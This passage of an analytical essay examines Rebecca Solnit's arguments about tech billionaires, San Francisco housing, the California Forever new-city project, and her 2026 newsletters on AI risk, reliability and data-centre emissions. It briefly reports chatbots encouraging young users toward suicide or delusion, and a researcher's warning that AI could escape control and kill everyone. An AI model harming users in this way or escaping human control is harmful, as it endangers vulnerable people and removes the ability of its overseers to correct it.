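### Would limits on political money be enough?

A critic can accept both of Solnit's premises and reject her conclusion. If the problem is that rich people can buy political influence, a democracy can limit their political spending without taking their wealth. San Francisco already caps donations to candidates at $500 per donor, but no such cap applies to donations to committees for or against ballot measures, including recalls.

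Getting rid of billionaires wouldn't close that gap. Someone with $20 million could have matched Oberndorf's donation, and a successful dentist could have given $50,000. People with far less than a billion dollars can have an outsized voice in San Francisco elections, so limiting donations would do more to narrow the gap than limiting wealth.

There are two good replies, and the first is legal. Berkeley once capped gifts to ballot-measure committees at $250, but in 1981 the US Supreme Court struck down the cap as a violation of free speech. Americans who want such caps would need either a Supreme Court willing to overturn that ruling or a constitutional amendment.

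Much of a billionaire's power doesn't come from campaign donations. No limit on donations would have stopped Musk from buying Twitter or Thiel from paying for someone else's lawsuit. Governments can also regulate platforms and satellites, and break up companies that grow too powerful, but they must pass and enforce those rules against people who can spend almost without limit to prevent it, and who may end up in the government themselves. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, mostly to help Donald Trump, and then led the new administration's drive to cut the federal government. When Solnit wrote in February 2024 that Sacks backed right-wing candidates for national office, he was only a donor. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that June, and in December Trump named him the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, a job that didn't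 require the Senate's approval.

These events make Solnit's fear look more reasonable than it did when the essay appeared, but they don't establish that billionaires and democracy are strictly incompatible. Voters elected Trump, and he could dismiss both men. Solnit makes a strong case that democracies with very large private fortunes will find it hard to keep that money out of politics. Her line "you can't really be in favour of both" overstates that case.

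### Too many tech workers or too few homes?

Solnit also accuses the billionaires of using their wealth to make San Francisco less affordable. Whether that is fair depends on why housing there costs so much. She blames the tech boom, as she did in the bus diaries, while her critics blame a shortage of homes. She had already argued with them about this ten years earlier.

In January 2014 Ben Adler, a writer for the environmental news site Grist, defended the tech companies' commuter buses and said that San Francisco had to build upward. Solnit replied in *Resisting Monoculture*, published in the magazine *Guernica*, that the city was already denser than any other major city in the West, and that Manhattan was denser still and exorbitantly expensive. She thought it would take socialism to provide excellent new housing for poorer families, which she supported but didn't expect soon. She also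 quoted a protest organiser's summary of a city survey, in which 31 per cent of the tech workers who rode the buses said they could not make the trip without them. This was useful evidence that the buses brought in people who would otherwise have lived nearer their offices.

Her second bus diary came out the following month and drew a reply from a tech worker, Christian Nicholson, in *Nostalgia and NIMBYism*, published in the San Francisco magazine *The Bold Italic*. ("NIMBY" stands for "not in my back yard".) Solnit had written that developers were building 48,000 homes. Nicholson said that only 4,900 were under construction and that most of the others, even if approved, would take many years. He pointed out that most of San Francisco was about three storeys high, while Paris, where he had lived, was seven. In his view, wealthy residents and the political left had together blocked building,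 and this had hurt tenants. He thought it made no sense to fight both development and evictions.

Nicholson made the stronger argument about supply. Manhattan is expensive because so many people want to live there, and it would presumably cost even more with half the apartments. But height alone doesn't make a city affordable if demand is high enough, and Nicholson's own example, Paris, has a similar weakness because it is expensive too.

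Events since then support both of them. When tech workers left during the pandemic, San Francisco's rents fell sharply, although the number of homes had barely changed. Now the AI boom has brought demand back. Redford (2026), in *The great vibes divergence*, an essay in the *Oakland Review of Books*, describes a housing crunch in San Francisco and says the gap between its rents and Oakland's is wider than it has been in a long time. Austin, Texas, also attracted tech companies and their employees, but it built apartments much faster, and rents there began to fall in 2023 while the population was still growing. A boom increases the number of people looking for homes, and the rate of building largely determines how much that raises rents.

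Both explanations fit a dispute in Atherton, a rich suburb south of San Francisco where, by Solnit's figures, the median home costs $7.9 million. In 2022 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his wife emailed the town to demand that it drop plans to allow apartment buildings, which they said would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". Solnit quotes this as proof of hypocrisy, because Andreessen was also investing in a new city. It is equally good evidence for Nicholson. Andreessen, one of the men who profited most from the boom, was trying to stop his own town from housing more people, but he was acting as a homeowner, and any of his neighbours could have sent the same email.

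### The new city in Solano County

Andreessen's other project was Flannery Associates, whose investors also include Laurene Powell Jobs, Reid Hoffman and Michael Moritz. The group spent about $800 million on Solano County farmland covering a much larger area than San Francisco. The local congressman accused it of using "secrecy, bullying and mobster tactics" against farming families. Solnit mocked the plan's pastel drawings and asked who would govern a city that a few rich people had founded and presumably owned. Her question is serious, but the plan would also add tens of thousands of homes, which people who blame high rents on scarcity have been asking for.

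The county told the group that it would not rezone farmland for a city. California Forever, as the project is now called, withdrew a ballot measure in 2024 and turned to the state. Wolffe and Yu (2026), in *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push*, report that it hired two former state senate leaders, who had both helped write important environmental laws, to lobby for a faster environmental review. It could also avoid the county's limits on building if the neighbouring town of Suisun City annexed the land. By then the plan, originally for a walkable city, also included a shipyard and a manufacturing hub. Its supporters, including building unions and pro-housing groups, said it could bring half a million jobs to California.

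Governor Gavin Newsom backed the shipyard plan. But the county supervisors voted against it on 25 August 2026, which ended the bill's chances for the year, as Wolffe and Yu (2026) report in *Solano supervisors say no to a shipyard deal for billionaire-backed California Forever*. The plan would have let the developers rely on an 18-year-old environmental report, according to CalMatters' *Surprise Solano County vote kills California Forever’s shipyard bill for this year* (2026).

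Five elected supervisors in a mostly rural county had turned down some of the richest people in the world and the governor of California. This is the best local evidence against Solnit's claim that such people answer to no one. But most developers would have given up after the first refusal, and California Forever can afford to keep trying, as Boudin's opponents could afford a second petition. A week after the vote, Suisun City and California Forever announced that they had completed the first phase of a property deal in the town's centre (CBS News, *Suisun City, California Forever announce deal for first phase*). The project was an issue in the town's mayoral election in November, and the incumbent, Alma Hernandez, led the early count (Jones, 2026, *Early results show Hernandez likely to keep Suisun mayoral seat*).

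## What does the essay say about AI, and what has Solnit said since?

Solnit hardly mentions AI in the essay. Apart from the passages on driverless cars, which run on AI, the term appears only once in the text on the London Review of Books website, in publicity for a startup that promised "cutting-edge AI" and "insightful exchanges". The startup's head is Gurbaksh Chahal, a tech entrepreneur whose violence against two women Solnit has just described. She quotes the publicity as an example of the industry's "flowery vagueness", and the mention of AI is incidental to her point.

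She also complains about automated phone lines and facial recognition. Many engineers would count both as AI, but she treats them as automation and surveillance. She doesn't discuss chatbots, or the danger that AI might escape human control or wipe people out, so calling the essay a critique of AI hype would overstate it. When it was published, ChatGPT had been public for fourteen months, and both its maker, OpenAI, and Anthropic had their headquarters in San Francisco.

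Some of what Solnit says about other technology also applies to AI. When a company gives a kindly reason for automating a job, she asks who will keep the money saved on wages. She thinks the owners usually do, and she traces the pattern back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Her question is a fair one about AI software that a company sells as a helper for the staff it may replace. But whatever the owners' motive, if rival firms buy the same software, competition may force prices down and pass some of the savings to customers.

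Solnit's charge that tech leaders promise "a glorious utopia" and deliver many kinds of dystopia also applies to AI, since AI companies make larger promises than taxi companies do. Her complaint about Mark Zuckerberg applies too. He said in 2023 that friends attending a gathering as holograms would "feel just as present as everyone else". Solnit objects that online contact is no substitute for company, and a chatbot companion offers even less company than a friend's hologram because no other person is involved.

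### Chatbots as friends

Solnit took up that subject in early 2026 in a Guardian long read, "What technology takes from us – and how to take it back", which covers the decisions people hand over to machines and chatbots as friends. It extends her idea of the great withdrawal. In 2024 she wrote about phones that distract people from strangers, but a chatbot can take another person's place in the conversation. Cause is as hard to establish here as it was with the silent cafés. People who are already lonely may be the most likely to befriend a chatbot, so finding that its users are lonely wouldn't show that it had isolated them.

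Her book *The Beginning Comes After the End*, published in March 2026, is about how far feminism, civil rights, environmentalism and other movements have changed the world over the past 70 years, and the backlash against them. In *Hope Is Not Naive*, Hayes interviewed her about the book for the podcast Movement Memos, and AI came up only in passing. Solnit said that tech oligarchs allow a lot of deepfake pornography online because it slightly increases their profits. Most of her thinking about AI in 2026 is in her newsletter, *Meditations in an Emergency*.

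### The fire alarm

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when an AI model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that those building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

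In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, published on 19 September, Solnit (2026) calls this the week that "someone pulled the fire alarm on AI". She quotes Coxon's "dire warning" at length and doesn't dispute it. Some people had suggested the warning was a publicity stunt, reasoning that a company looks powerful if its product might destroy the world. Solnit sees this suspicion as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry.

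Then she turns to the climate. She writes that her "climate associates" had pointed out that nobody needs to wonder whether AI might try to destroy the world, because the companies are already destroying it by burning fossil fuel to run data centres. She sums up their view as a call to look at present destruction "rather than look ahead to potential dangers". It isn't entirely clear how much of this view she shares. She plainly endorses the claim about present damage, supporting it with evidence and accusing the companies of racing to burn the most carbon. The advice to stop looking ahead appears in her summary of her associates' view, and she neither argues for it separately nor distances herself from it.

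Two months later she was more dismissive, and this time she was speaking for herself. *Tech Kings vs. No Kings* (Solnit, 2026), published on the day of Anthropic's first public share offering, describes a prospectus that "threatens colossal disaster" while promising a "fantasy utopia". Solnit adds that people in the industry seem to enjoy imagining a future catastrophe like one in an "exciting yet-to-be-realized sci-fi movie", while contributing to a climate disaster that is already familiar.

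In that remark, Solnit is explaining why people in the industry talk of catastrophe, not denying that one could happen. Across the two newsletters, she is willing to report the warnings as serious, but she distrusts many of the people who give them and worries much more about damage she can already see. Her distrust is reasonable when an executive is selling shares, although American law requires a company to list its risks in a prospectus, so the grim passages aren't there only for excitement. It is less convincing in the case of Coxon, who gave up his job. Someone who enjoys predicting disaster can also be right about it, so people's motives don't show how large the danger is.

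### Tech kings

In the November newsletter, Solnit also extends her older argument about feudalism to AI. Her example is Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips behind the AI boom, after reports about his personal conduct. Wealthy people in tech, with Elon Musk at the top of the list, had signed a petition to bring him back. Solnit compares their idea of accountability to that of the French kings before the Revolution, and says Silicon Valley and the Trump administration have nearly merged.

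Nvidia reinstated Huang four days after she published this. NPR reported that President Trump claimed credit and that the board cited government advice when it decided Huang's return posed no risk to national security. That is good evidence for the closeness she describes. But Solnit states as fact that Huang knowingly broke the law on selling chips to China, and no court or agency has found that he did. Newsweek reported in December that Huang told a Senate hearing Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing. The passage Solnit quotes from the historian Heather Cox Richardson instead describes a loophole that lets Chinese firms legally rent the chips in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

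She is similarly quick to blame Musk for new limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink, his satellite internet service. The Guardian report she quotes says the US government manages the terminals, and links the limits to pressure from the Trump administration. If so, the worry is instead that a state is using a billionaire's network for its own ends.

Solnit also says the AI boom is "widely thought to be a bubble" and that it has propped up the stock market and drawn investment away from other industries. The evidence for a bubble is mixed. Xinhua reported two days before the newsletter that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, so the boom has real sales behind it. But chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

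### Does it work?

In September Solnit wrote that AI's uses are "for the most part questionable to disturbing", and gave examples to show that it is unreliable. She wrote that companies that had replaced people with AI were rehiring them because the AI "turned out to be crap", and linked to a report that Ford had taken back 350 veteran engineers for quality control. The New Mexico Supreme Court rebuked a lawyer for filing a brief that cited witnesses and testimony his AI had apparently made up. According to CNN, an AI-assisted military report claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, which one source called "entirely false" and said had "almost started a war". Solnit also mentioned young people who died by suicide after chatbots had encouraged them or drawn them into delusion.

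Her weakest example is a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealth of using an AI model with "a 90% error rate" to deny care to elderly patients. The figure is the families' allegation about how often denials were overturned on appeal. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have better cases, so the model's actual error rate could be far lower. UnitedHealth denies that the model decides who gets care. The model also predicts how long a patient will need treatment, which makes it a different kind of software from the chatbot that misled the lawyer.

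The other cases are serious, but because they are all failures, they can't show how often AI fails. By late 2026 AI systems were succeeding at things few people can do, and such systems can't reasonably be called useless. In November the community that maintains Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude.

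AI's everyday performance is much less even. OpenAI reported the same month that its AI agents had completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users. NPR described a test of seven chatbots before the midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

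The proof and the lawyer's brief differ largely in how they were checked. A computer checked every line of the proof, while apparently nobody read the brief carefully before it reached the judges. Solnit's examples therefore make a good case against trusting AI where mistakes are hard to spot or come to light too late. They don't support the broader idea that AI doesn't work. Still, better AI wouldn't answer all of her objections, since an accurate system for choosing military targets may disturb her more than an inaccurate one.

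### Gas, coal and data centres

Solnit's claims about energy are easier to check. In November she cited new projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (1 trillion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that carbon dioxide emissions from data centres would rise by 70 per cent, mainly because of AI. The fuels are much as Solnit describes them. Data centres in the United States may get 60 per cent of their power from gas, while China turns to coal, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026).

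In September she had written that AI could amount to "a big new nation with a big new carbon footprint". For electricity this is about right, because 1,000 terawatt-hours is close to what Japan uses in a year. A rough sum gives the scale of the emissions. An efficient gas plant releases about 0.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for each terawatt-hour, so if every data centre in the world ran on gas in 2030:

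1,000 terawatt-hours × 0.4 million tonnes ≈ 400 million tonnes

That is roughly what France emits, and less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions of about 50 billion tonnes a year. If all the power came from coal, the share would be about 2 per cent. Data centres handle email, films and newsletters as well as AI. The IEA attributes three-quarters of the growth to AI, which is a smaller amount than three-quarters of the total.

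This is why some people who care about the climate think AI gets too much of the blame. In *Hold my (warm) beer*, McKibben (2026) quotes Aniket Shah, who heads sustainability strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, as saying that growing demand from data centres is "not in the top five" causes of emissions. McKibben also cites Al Gore, who says that many other activities emit far more than AI data centres. Solnit's phrase about companies trying to "destroy the earth right now" is hard to reconcile with those proportions.

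Still, emissions have to fall almost to zero, and those from data centres are rising. One of Solnit's examples is a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant that Amazon plans for a data centre in Pecos County, Texas. At full capacity, it would produce about 67 terawatt-hours a year, a fifteenth of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. Plants like that can burn gas for decades. Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, warns that the data centres now planned in the United States could add up to 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, equal to 45 per cent of the American power industry's emissions. That looks like a worst case, because efficient gas plants would emit that much only if they generated more electricity than the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide in 2030. Many of the projects may also never open.

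Solnit calls it a "glib excuse" to say that AI will eventually help solve climate change, because people already have the solutions and only need to act on them. She told Hayes that the obstacles are political. Her case is strong for electricity and cars, since wind turbines, solar panels and electric vehicles are already on sale. Steel, cement and long-distance flight are harder to clean up, and new discoveries could help there. But the chance of a future discovery doesn't mean that anyone has to power a data centre with gas today.

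### One danger at a time?

Even if Solnit were right about all the present damage, it wouldn't follow that people should ignore what might come later. A present harm is more certain than a predicted one, but it may be much smaller. To rank the two, she would need some view of how likely Coxon's catastrophe is. The advice also seems inconsistent with climate activism, since activists spent decades asking governments to act on scientists' forecasts before most of the damage was visible.

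Solnit takes her description of a data centre as a device for burning gas from Bill McKibben, a climate writer and campaigner. In the post she quotes, *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, McKibben (2026) treats AI and climate change as threats that politicians could take on together. AI leaders had just said they would support some kind of slowdown, and he thought this might create an opening for "common sense across the entire apocalypse front". He credited the people fighting data centres in their own towns and "the courage of a few kids in the AI industry".

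Some measures would serve both causes. A limit on new data centres would cut emissions and could also slow the training of more powerful AI. Other measures would help with only one. Running a data centre on solar power would cut emissions but wouldn't prevent it from being used to train a dangerous model, and testing that model for safety wouldn't reduce emissions from a gas turbine in Texas. Governments would need separate rules for each cause. The two also compete for attention, as Shah complained when AI began to dominate talks before New York's climate week in September. But the campaign against data centres has already drawn in people worried about noise, water, electricity bills, the climate and AI itself. Solnit told Hayes that the left damages itself when people nitpick over minor differences despite having "major things in common", which is a good argument for keeping the two causes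 together.
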